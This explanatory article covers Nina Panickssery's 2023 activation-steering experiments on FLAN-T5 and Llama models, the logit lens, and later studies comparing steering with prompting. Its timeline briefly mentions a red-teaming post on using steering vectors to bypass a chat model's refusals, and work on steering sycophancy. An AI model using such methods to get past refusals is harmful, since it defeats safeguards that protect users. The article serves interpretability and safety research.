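# Nina Panickssery's 2023 experiments on adding, decoding and comparing language-model activations

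## What activation adding is and how the 2023 posts came about

Activation adding is a way of changing what a language model writes by altering its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each piece of text, while it runs. The prompt and the weights learned in training stay the same. The experimenter runs the model on some other text, records the activations, scales them, and adds them in partway through the model's run on the prompt. If the output stays fluent and its content shifts towards the other text, this gives some evidence about how the model represents meaning, as well as a low-effort way to control what it writes. In 2023 Nina Panickssery tried this in several short posts on the forum LessWrong, using Google's FLAN-T5 and Meta's Llama and Llama 2.

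Panickssery wrote most of the 2023 posts in the summer cohort of SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored her for *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*. She now does pretraining research at Anthropic. According to her *Research* page, she was previously a software engineer at Stripe and studied biomedical engineering at Imperial College London.

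In 2023 Panickssery published as Nina Rimsky. Her experiments led to the paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023). The name Rimsky is also on the accompanying forum post of 2 January 2024, *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, and on the paper's conference version of August 2024. Her forum account and her own list of publications now use Panickssery, so the same work appears under both names.

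### One token's way through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama models, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, also called blocks. Activation adding is easiest to understand if you think of the vector as a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result to it.

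Take the token "is" at the end of "The capital of Germany is", and call its residual vector on entering a layer x. A Llama layer does this:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Norm stands for normalisation. Llama divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²), where d is the number of entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. It normalises only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP, so the residual stream keeps its full size. After a very large vector is added, the later layers still produce updates of ordinary size, so the added vector can dominate the residual stream through the last layer.

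Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. From each token's normalised vector the model computes a query, a key and a value. To update "is", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and sum), divides by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The result is a weighted average of the values. For all tokens at once:

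Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Queries and keys determine how much each earlier token counts, and the values supply the content. Llama-7B does this in 32 parallel "heads", each using vectors of 128 numbers, then joins the results and multiplies them by one more matrix. This gives the attention output, which the model adds to the residual stream. The MLP, a small ordinary neural network, then processes each token separately.

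After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. (Applying this final step to a vector from the middle of the stack is the "logit lens", which Panickssery took up in her post on decoding Llama 2.)

### The GPT-2-XL work

An experiment on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, prompted Panickssery's work. Alex Turner and several co-authors posted it in May 2023 and later wrote it up as *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which calls the method activation addition. People had steered models with vectors before, but they often searched for the vector with gradient descent, the optimisation procedure used in training. Activation addition needs only two short prompts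 that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate".

The experimenter runs the model on each of the two prompts, padded to the same length, and records the residual stream on its way into some layer. Subtracting one record from the other gives the steering vector. Then comes a run on the prompt to be continued. At the chosen layer the experimenter adds the steering vector, scaled by a multiplier, and lets the run finish:

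h_new = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

The vector h is the residual stream of the prompt at that layer, h₊ and h₋ are the recorded activations for "Love" and "Hate", and c is the multiplier, which Turner and colleagues call the injection coefficient. A typical setting for this pair was c = 5, with the vector added before layer 6 of the model's 48. The unsteered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" by calling the person the most disgusting thing it had ever seen. With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

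The intervention changes less than the formula suggests. Both short prompts open with the same start-of-text marker, and since nothing comes before it, its activations are identical in the two runs and cancel. The rest of the vector is added at the next position, which in the main prompt is the word "I". Changing the activations at that one token, in an early layer, is enough to reverse the meaning of the sentence.

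The activations for "Love" encode more than the idea of love. They also reflect, for instance, that the text is one short English word, and they include whatever all activations have in common. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" removes much of this and leaves the contrast between the two words. In the GPT-2-XL experiments, adding "Love" alone produced rather unloving text, even with a multiplier of ten, and subtracting just the activations for a blank space improved the results.

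The showpiece completions are the weakest part of the evidence, since Turner and colleagues picked roughly the best of three and couldn't find a vector for "speak French" after an hour of trying. Their measurements are stronger evidence. They injected a "weddings" vector at one layer after another and counted wedding-related words. The vector worked even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At its best it succeeded more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without steering.

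One version of the paper, which first appeared as *Activation Addition* (2023), claimed that the method beat all rivals at reducing toxic text and at turning negative film reviews positive. The team dropped this claim in a later revision. On one standard set of prompts, their method cut toxicity by 20%, compared with 29% for the best competitor, and on text from the message board /pol/ by 6% against 37%, with a large loss of fluency.

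This does not affect the more basic finding that one can add the activations of one run to those of another and get sensible text, even though the model isn't trained to handle such additions. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that a model represents features of its input as directions in activation space, and that a direction means roughly the same thing across many inputs.

Panickssery built on this method and simplified it further, with no opposite prompt and no subtraction. Her stated goal in *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5* was to assess how far higher-level concepts combine linearly inside a model. She took the activations of a whole second prompt, the mixing input, and added them to those of the main input, the prompt the model is continuing. The sum includes the second prompt's wording and task as well as its topic, so it is harder to tell which of these caused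 a change in the output. In her later posts, she used subtraction again to make the behaviour vectors on which Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is based.

### Three places to add a vector

Turner and colleagues added their vector to the input of a layer, which is the output of the previous layer. Panickssery used three different points across her posts, and they are not interchangeable.

With FLAN-T5, she made the addition once, to the full output of a single block (x″ in the notation above), so only the later blocks operated on the changed vector.

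With Llama-7B she moved inside the attention step, at the suggestion of Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher with whom she has also written other posts. There she added the mixing input's attention values to the main input's:

softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) (V + V_mixing)

The main input still determines the queries, keys and attention weights of that layer. The content that moves between tokens changes, but the choice of which tokens to draw on does not. Later layers compute their queries and keys from the altered stream, so their attention weights can change. If V_mixing has the same vector at every position, every token receives the same shift regardless of the attention weights, because they add up to one.

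In *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, Panickssery added a vector to the attention output, after the model had joined the heads and multiplied the result by the final matrix. The layer then adds that output to the residual stream, so this is equivalent to adding the vector directly to the stream halfway through the layer. The same layer's MLP is the first component to process the added vector.

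So "layer 14" may refer to different interventions in different posts. Anyone combining the posts into a single map of where concepts are represented would have to account for this and for the differences between the models.

### The models, and how to compare vectors between them

FLAN-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder turns the entire prompt into vectors using attention in both directions, so the first word's vector can depend on the last word. A separate decoder then produces the answer token by token. It uses its own earlier tokens and, through a second attention step, the encoder's final vectors. Panickssery used two sizes of the model, one with 80 million parameters and 8 encoder blocks, and the other with 250 million parameters and 12 encoder blocks.

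Llama, like GPT-2-XL, is decoder-only, so a single stack of layers processes both the prompt and the continuation, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Adding a vector in FLAN-T5's encoder changes the representation of the question before the decoder has produced any of the answer. In Llama, however, the layers whose activations an experimenter alters must also produce a grammatical next word. A commenter on the FLAN-T5 post asked why Panickssery had worked on encoders, given that GPT-4 and GPT-2-XL are decoder-only. She replied that FLAN-T5 was easy to fine-tune and offered a different architecture to test, accepted the point, and went on to Llama-7B.

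Llama 2 comes in two versions with the same architecture. Meta trained the base model to predict the next token of ordinary text. It then made the chat model by training the base model further, first on instructions paired with good answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If you give the base model a question, it may well continue with more questions, while the chat model will normally answer.

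Because the two versions have the same layers and the same vector length, one can compute a vector for a behaviour in each, say for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and check whether the two point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so it is exactly 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which differ only in length. It is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are perpendicular, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions.

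Cosine similarities should be read differently for vectors of 4,096 numbers than for vectors of two. Two random vectors of that length are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, so a value of 0.3 would be much larger than expected by chance. But real activations aren't random, and they tend to share large components whatever the text is about, which raises their cosine similarities. This is another reason to compare differences between activations rather than the raw vectors.

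### The posts in order

The decoding post appeared between 18 July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, and 28 July, when Panickssery published another post that linked to it. The FLAN-T5 post and then the Llama-7B post came between the GPT-2-XL work of May and the decoding post.

- Between May and late July 2023, *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*: do the concepts in two prompts combine when one adds their activations?
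- Shortly afterwards, a follow-up on Llama-7B: does the mixing carry over to a larger, decoder-only model?
- Between 18 and 28 July 2023, *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*: which words do the activations inside each layer correspond to, and do those words show where to add a vector?
- 28 July 2023, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*: does a vector for sycophancy on matters of opinion also affect truthfulness about common misconceptions?
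- 9 August 2023, a second post on sycophancy: can such a vector steer a model that has been through RLHF?
- After 9 August 2023, a post on red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures: can steering bypass a chat model's refusals, as Panickssery later described the aim?
- October 2023, a comparison of Llama 2's base and chat models: do the vectors for a behaviour agree between the two models, and from layer to layer?
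- December 2023, the CAA paper by Rimsky and colleagues: how well do vectors averaged over many pairs of answers steer Llama 2?

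## Mixing two prompts inside FLAN-T5 and Llama-7B

In her FLAN-T5 and Llama-7B experiments, Panickssery looked for concept mixing, in which adding one prompt's activations to another's produces an output that combines the ideas in both. Two other outcomes can look similar. The model may answer only the added prompt, or it may put the two ideas side by side without connecting them. If the main prompt is about winning a prize and the added prompt is about an injury, "proud of winning despite the injury" would be a mixture, "in pain" a replacement, and "proud and in pain" a juxtaposition. A mixture is the most interesting result because it suggests that the rest of the model can process the sum of two sets of activations as a single new meaning.

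### Feelings and recipes in FLAN-T5

Panickssery finetuned the 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 to list the ingredients of a dish, and the 250-million-parameter version to describe how someone would feel in a given situation. She generated the training examples with GPT-3.5. Models this small often get such tasks wrong without finetuning, and she didn't want ordinary mistakes to confuse the results. She picked these tasks because a hybrid recipe or a mixed feeling is easy to recognise.

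For each pair of prompts, Panickssery ran the model on the mixing input and recorded the activations after one encoder block. She then ran it on the main input and added the recorded activations, scaled by a multiplier, to those after the same block.

In the first example in *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, the main input asks how someone would feel on winning a poetry competition, and the mixing input asks the same about breaking a leg. Panickssery made the addition after block 9 of 12 and got these answers:

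- 0.1x: "elated, proud, and elated for their talent and hard work paying off"
- 1x: pain and surprise, but also "triumph for overcoming a challenging physical and mental challenge"
- 1.5x: "devastated, upset, and a bit scared"
- 10x: "pain, shock, and determination to get back to the proper care"

At 1x, the model's answer describes the injury as something the person overcomes, which is the clearest case of mixing in the post. By 1.5x the answer no longer mentions the prize, and at 10x it is close to the model's normal answer about a broken leg. In the one pair where Panickssery went up to 100x, the model gave its normal answer to the mixing input word for word.

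### Why the multiplier shifts the balance

Panickssery didn't explain this pattern, but geometry accounts for much of it. FLAN-T5 normalises vectors at the same points as Llama, including after the encoder's last block, so the parts of the model that use these vectors respond to the sum's direction, not its length.

Suppose the main activation is (1, 0) and the mixing activation is (0, 1), two perpendicular vectors of length 1. With multiplier k, the sum is (1, k), and its cosine similarities are:

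cosine with main = 1 / √(1 + k²)

cosine with mixing = k / √(1 + k²)

At 0.1x, the sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the main vector, so the main vector is almost unchanged. At 1x, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each vector. At 10x, it has a cosine of 0.995 with the mixing vector, so very little of the main input remains.

Real activations are not perpendicular, especially here, where both prompts open with the same question. Call the part they share s, and the parts specific to each prompt p and q. The sum is then (s + p) + k(s + q). If the shared part is large, normalising has about the same effect as dividing by 1 + k, which gives:

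s + p / (1 + k) + kq / (1 + k)

This is a weighted average of the two prompts. The part they share keeps its full strength, which would explain why the model still describes feelings at every multiplier. The part specific to each prompt has half its strength at 1x, and at 10x the two specific parts have 1/11 and 10/11 of theirs.

The geometry is not enough to predict the scale at which one prompt takes over from the other. At 1.5x, the sum should still have a cosine of 0.55 with the main vector, but the answer about the poetry prize contains no pride. When Panickssery paired creating a painting with falling off a horse, the 1x answer had no trace of the fall, and the feelings mixed only at 1.5x.

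### Does the model really combine the concepts?

One pair in the recipe task combines a request for the ingredients of a ham sandwich (the main input) with a request for those of a cheese sandwich (the mixing input). A successful mixture would obviously be a ham and cheese sandwich. With mixing at 1x after the last of the 8 encoder blocks, the model listed bread, lettuce, tomato, mayonnaise, mustard, salt and pepper, but neither ham nor cheese.

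One might expect this from averaging. Both sandwiches contain bread and lettuce, so these stay at full strength, while ham and cheese each drop to half and may be too weak to appear. Averaging two prompts can therefore produce what they have in common rather than everything in both.

Other recipes came out better. Tacos and chicken pie gave a plausible hybrid list with chicken, tortillas, lettuce and sour cream. Spinach pasta and beef burritos gave ground beef, tomato sauce and guacamole, but no pasta, spinach or tortillas. Results for the feelings prompts were uneven too. In two of the eight pairs in the post, the 1x answer shows no trace of the mixing input. For winning a chess tournament and breaking an arm, the model's answer included pride, disappointment and a statement that the person had lost something important, which is nearer to putting the two prompts side by side than to mixing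 them.

A commenter asked how Panickssery would measure whether the content was correctly mixed, rather than unrelated concepts placed side by side. She replied that the model often seemed to mix concepts "in some subjective sense", most visibly where it combined victory and injury into overcoming adversity. She suggested testing larger models and having GPT-4 score the combinations. Neither post includes such scores.

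She also told the commenter that adding the activations after later blocks gave better mixtures, while adding them after earlier blocks was more likely to give strange juxtapositions. Her example paired baking a delicious banana cake with an injury on a hike, at 1.5x. When the activations were added after block 1, the model wrote only about pain and disappointment, which was a replacement rather than a mixture. When they were added after block 12, it wrote about pain, surprise and "a sense of accomplishment for overcoming the mistake".

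Block 12 is the last in the encoder, so no encoder block processed that sum, and the decoder must have turned it into a coherent feeling. The example is therefore good evidence that the decoder can interpret the sum of two representations, but weaker evidence that the encoder combines concepts by addition.

Adding activations inside the decoder worked much worse and often caused grammatical errors. Panickssery attributed this to the encoder representing the input and the decoder writing from that representation, so a change in the decoder comes late and can leave it with a confusing mixture. She suspected that decoder-only models would be more robust because they have no separate encoder.

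### Adding attention values in Llama-7B

Her first test on Llama-7B used "People who break their legs generally feel" as the main input and "People who win the lottery generally feel" as the mixing input. Without mixing, the model continued the first prompt by mentioning pain in the lower leg and the second by mentioning a blessing from God. With the lottery prompt's attention values added at layer 12 of 32, it wrote that people who break their legs "feel better after a few days". This could be a mixture of injury and good fortune, but it is also an ordinary thing to write about an injury.

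Here she was adding the mixing input's attention values to the main input's (V + V_mixing) instead of adding whole block outputs. To see what this does to a single token t, write aₜᵢ for the attention weight that t gives to position i, vᵢ for the main input's value there, mᵢ for the mixing value and c for the multiplier. The attention output for t becomes:

Σᵢ aₜᵢ(vᵢ + c mᵢ) = Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ + c Σᵢ aₜᵢmᵢ

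If the mixing value is the same vector m at every position, it comes out of the last sum. The attention weights add up to one, so what remains is:

Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ + c m

If the mixing values are the same at every position, each token gets its normal attention output plus the same fixed vector. For instance, suppose the attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values are the single numbers 2, 5 and 1. The output is 1.4 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.5. Adding 3 to each value gives 3.5 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 5.5, which is exactly 3 more. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) proved the general result for an attention head in *DISCO*. If the mixing values differ between positions, each token instead gets its normal output plus an average of them, weighted by the main input's attention.

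Panickssery mentioned that the lottery result changed when she took the values from a different token, and people with broken legs now felt better "when they are walking on crutches". This suggests that she used the values of a single token. If she added them at every position, her method was equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the attention output.

Panickssery wrote that adding only the values gave more intelligible results than adding the full block output in almost all cases, but she didn't say why. One possible reason is that a block's full output also contains much of the model's preparation for the next word, so adding it would bring in the mixing input's next word along with its topic. Torop and colleagues later found that values are a good place to add vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their method, which changes queries, values or both, came first in 13 of 16 experiments,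 but it used averaged vectors and selected attention heads, so they did not test Panickssery's simpler version.

These are some of her Llama-7B examples:

| Main input | Mixing input | Layer | Multiplier | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My favourite food is | I am vegan, I like animals, I like nature | 20 | 10 | "a veggie burger" |
| My favourite food is | I am a carnivore, I love meat | 20 | 10 | "a good old fashioned burger" |
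| The capital of Germany is | Baguettes, Cheese, Croissants | 25 | 17 | "Paris, but the capital of France is Paris" |
| My favorite characters in movies are usually | I am an evil deceptive AI | 20 | 10 | "the villains" |
| My favorite characters in movies are usually | I am an evil deceptive AI | 20 | −10 | "the ones that are a little off" |
| When I meet friends I generally | I am helpful, harmless and honest | 20 | 10 | "have a few things in mind that I want to talk about" |
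| When I meet friends I generally | I am helpful, harmless and honest | 20 | −10 | "do not ask them what they are doing" |

The Llama multipliers aren't comparable with those for FLAN-T5, where 10x usually wiped out the main input's effect. In FLAN-T5, Panickssery scaled a whole block output, which is as large as the vector she added it to. In Llama, she scaled the values of a single layer, and one layer's attention output is usually small compared with a residual stream that has built up over 20 layers.

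The Germany example is the most striking because the mixing input mentions neither France nor Paris, so the model must have linked the foods to France and France to Paris. It is less impressive as an example of mixing, since French content replaced the German content and the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

The food examples are harder to judge. Panickssery didn't print an unsteered continuation for any of the five main inputs in the Llama-7B post. Both food continuations are about a burger and go on with "I love them", so the model may well have written about burgers without steering, in which case the vegan prompt contributed one word.

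Panickssery wrote that negative multipliers often moved the output in an opposite direction, but this happened in only one of her two examples. Subtracting "helpful, harmless and honest" produced someone with no interest in their friends' jobs, marriages or children. Subtracting "evil deceptive AI" produced quirky characters rather than heroes, the obvious opposite of villains. Subtraction need not produce a clean opposite, because the subtracted activations also reflect the prompt's wording and grammar. In her code repository, *LM-exp* (username nrimsky), she labels these experiments "pure act-adds from single forward passes", meaning that she took each vector from one run instead of averaging over many pairs.

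She first looked for good layers by trial and error, then automated the additions over all attention heads with different multipliers. Later layers with high multipliers worked best. At earlier layers, the effect was negligible or the output became nonsensical. She gave no scores for this search either, and it is unclear how many failed attempts there were for each example she printed.

### Added vectors against prompting

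The easiest way to get a vegan answer from a language model is to put "I am vegan" in the prompt. Panickssery didn't compare adding vectors with prompting, but several later studies did. They generally built their vectors from many examples, which should give cleaner vectors than a single prompt does.

Prompting has far outperformed difference-of-means vectors on broad collections of concepts. A difference-of-means vector is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each response for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the three ratings gave an overall score from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors.

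*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, and measured their side effects. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, difference-of-means vectors raised the concept rating by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26, while prompting raised the rating by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. In *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used more practical tests of instruction following and multi-step tool use, prompting also beat every steering method tested in all three models.

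A fixed vector may be too crude an imitation of a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that prompting changes activations by different amounts at different tokens, and that common steering methods don't account for this. A method that learned how strongly to steer each token compared well with prompting on AxBench and personas, although prompting remained better for complex instructions.

Steering a model with added vectors works much better for some targets than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For personas such as vegans and pirates, steering scored 67.1 and prompting 88.7, and the gap was even wider for public figures. Panickssery's vegan example is therefore of a kind where prompting normally works better.

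How CAA compares with prompting also depends on the model. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that CAA beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in Gemma 2 9B, but did worse than prompting on personality and emotion in Qwen3 8B. On AxBench concepts, CAA scored less than half as high as prompting in both models.

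Xenos and colleagues also tested vectors that contain more than their intended concept. They built vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one topic cluster. These vectors pointed largely towards that topic, and their steering score fell by 46%. A vector from a single prompt is an extreme case, since all of it comes from one text on one topic.

Even carefully averaged vectors don't work on every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat was more reliable for a behaviour when the activation differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. An experimenter with only one mixing input can't check this, because there is nothing to compare it with. Results may not carry over to other models either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested related methods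 on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them.

The effects may still be real. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared CAA vectors with random vectors of the same size and with vectors built from shuffled labels. The CAA vectors changed behaviour far more, so the direction matters, not just the fact that the activations were disturbed. Panickssery's mixing experiments had no such control. Raj also measured the effect on general performance, choosing settings that kept the drop in scores on three general tests within a limit and then trying them on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

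The AxBench results also complicate Panickssery's finding that later layers with high multipliers work best. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each model. Consistent with her finding, increasing the multiplier at the later layer made the concept more prominent across almost the whole range, while at the earlier layer the effect rose and then fell. But larger multipliers also made the answers less relevant to the instruction, and difference-of-means vectors scored higher overall at the earlier layer in both models. Judging outputs mainly by signs of the added concept will therefore tend to favour later layers more than judging them by answer quality as well.

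## Reading Llama-2-7B's intermediate layers to choose where to intervene

In her Llama-7B experiments, Panickssery had searched for good layers by trying them. In *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, posted on 21 July 2023, she tried to predict a good layer instead. She turned the activations inside each layer into words, looked for the layer where words relevant to the prompt first appeared, and added a vector there.

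### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies a model's final step early, which is possible because the residual vector has the same length after every layer. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. For one token of a prompt, it works like this:

1. Run the model and record the residual vector h after some layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h.
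3. Multiply by the output matrix W, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token.
4. Apply softmax and list the most probable tokens.

LogitLens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(h))

The method needs no training. The final residual vector is h plus the updates from all later layers, and the lens leaves those updates out.

nostalgebraist gave two reasons why vectors from the middle of a model might make sense when decoded this way. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither is a guarantee. A model could do exactly the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

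Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the output matrix treats the first as the score for "Berlin" and the second as the score for "Paris". If a middle layer happens to store Berlin in the second number, the vector (0, 3) represents Berlin, but the logit lens gives "Paris". The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer, which in this example would swap the two numbers:

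TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained the matrix A and the vector b to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. They had found the plain lens unreliable in several models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

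The tuned lens can hide intermediate steps that look different from the final answer, because it is trained to match that answer. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues therefore used the plain lens to study Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), with code that Panickssery had shared.

Panickssery also used the plain lens, but at more points than Belrose and colleagues, who decoded only the output of whole layers. She decoded four activations within a layer: the attention output, the residual stream after that output was added, the MLP output, and the stream after that was added. Decoding the attention or MLP output alone shows what that part of the layer contributes, while the stream also contains everything from earlier layers. nostalgebraist had already looked at attention and MLP contributions in a 2021 notebook, and *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) built the same four points into a toolkit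 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Decoding these outputs separately discards their size, because each one is normalised first. An attention output of (0, 1) gives the same words as one of (0, 100), but adding the first to a stream of (10, 0) barely changes it, while the second dominates the sum. You therefore can't tell from a clear word in an attention output whether the output had much effect.

### From "is" to "Berlin"

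Panickssery's main example decodes the last token of "The capital of Germany is". She numbered the layers from 0 to 31:

- First block: the top token is "nt".
- Layer 11: "Metropol" and the Cyrillic "град" ("grad"), which she read as words for "city" in other languages.
- Layer 14: relevant context in English.
- Layer 19: "Capital" and "Germany" begin to combine into "Berlin".
- Layers 20 to 24: the probability of "Berlin" rises from under 1% to 96%.
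- Layers 24 to 31: "Berlin" becomes less certain as other continuations gain, such as "a", "the", "home" and "located".

The later part of this trace agrees with *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues. They used the tuned lens on factual questions and found that single-token answers first appeared around layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers.

Panickssery took "nt" as a sign that the first block predicts whatever most often follows "is", as in "isn't". But "nt" comes directly after "is" only when the writer leaves out the apostrophe, and "a" or "the" is probably far more common. Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens that early layers mostly produce very common tokens, in Llama 2 7B among other models. They got mostly rarer tokens with the plain lens and concluded that it fails to decode early layers. So Panickssery may be right about what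 the first block does, but "nt" is poor evidence for it.

The layer 11 words are ambiguous too, since tokens are often word fragments. "Metropol" could be the start of "Metropolitan", and "град" is also the start of the Russian word for "degree". Her reading is plausible because both tokens fit the topic.

Wendler and colleagues designed their prompts to avoid such ambiguity. They gave Llama 2 a few French words with their Chinese translations, ended with the French word for "flower", and tracked the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern held for all three sizes of Llama 2.

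This doesn't necessarily mean that Llama 2 translates into English and back. Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle-layer vector lies in directions that barely affect the word scores. They suggested that the middle layers work with abstract concepts, which are closer to English words because about 90% of the training text was English.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) adds causal evidence from Claude. It uses the Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect instead of leaving them out. When the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" made Claude answer with the Chinese word for "long".

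Panickssery's Germany prompt can't show such a detour because both the prompt and the answer are in English. Her trace does contain relevant words earlier than Wendler and colleagues' results might suggest, but they measured only the correct answer, while she looked for anything related to it.

### Adding vectors where the words appear

To test whether decoding helps choose a layer, Panickssery took the attention activations for "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette", multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the attention output for the Germany prompt. When she added them at layer 14, where English context had first appeared, the model wrote that the capital of Germany is "the city of Paris". When she added them at layer 13, it wrote "the most popular city in the world". She then decoded the later layers of the layer 14 run, and at layer 19 "France" appeared alongside "Germany" and "Capital".

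This is what she predicted, but the result comes from one prompt and two neighbouring layers. She picked the multiplier by trial and used it in all her tests, so another value might have worked at layer 13. Similar foods had also produced "Paris" at layer 25 in her earlier Llama-7B experiment, though with a different kind of addition.

The large difference between layers 13 and 14 is also odd, since a vector added at layer 13 stays in the residual stream and reaches layer 14 anyway. The two vectors may have differed. If Panickssery recorded each one at the layer where she added it, as her description suggests, the layer 13 vector may not have contained "France" yet. The result would then depend on how far the model had processed the text about croissants, not on when the Germany prompt is easiest to change. Adding the layer 14 vector at layer 13, and the layer 13 vector at layer 14, would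 settle this.

The layer 14 continuation also named Paris as the capital of France and of the United States. Panickssery kept adding the vector as the model wrote, and it seems to have pushed the model towards Paris whatever the country. If the intervention had replaced Germany with France, the same vector should also change the answer to "People in Germany speak" to French. The Anthropic researchers ran a similar test, replacing France with China, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. The model's top answer became correct for the new concept in 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength.

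Panickssery's second example began "Artificial Intelligence will impact the world in many ways, particularly". The attention output of layer 16 decoded to words about jobs and employment, so she predicted that activations related to a profession would change the continuation if she added them before that point. She added them at layer 14:

| Added text | Field the model named |
|---|---|
| None | Healthcare |
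| bananas | Agriculture |
| juggling, circus | Entertainment |
| boxing, wrestling | Sports |
| cooking, baking | Food |

All four additions worked, and the model named the wider field rather than just repeating the added words. This is better evidence than the Germany example because there are more cases and an unsteered continuation to compare them with. But almost any topic fits after "particularly", so the prompt is easy to steer. Her hypothesis also implies that additions after layer 16 should work less well, but she didn't report any.

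### Later tests of decoding as a guide to steering

Billa (2026) tested the general idea on a larger scale in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Billa measured how often the logit lens's top token at each layer was the correct next word, then added difference-of-means vectors and measured how much they raised the probability of a target word. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best lens accuracy for a concept predicted how well it could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

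Lens accuracy also predicted at which layers steering worked, but both lens accuracy and steering effects increase with depth. After Billa controlled for depth, the correlation across layers was 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant. In a demonstration similar to Panickssery's, Billa tried to steer prompts with the answer "London" towards "Paris". This worked at the late layer chosen using the lens but had no effect at the middle layer.

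*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Nadaf's vectors were the average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as forming plurals or naming capitals, minus the average on prompts without examples. They worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the correct answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the lens failed to find the answer at any layer. In only three did the lens find the answer when steering failed. Using a simplified tuned lens hardly changed these results.

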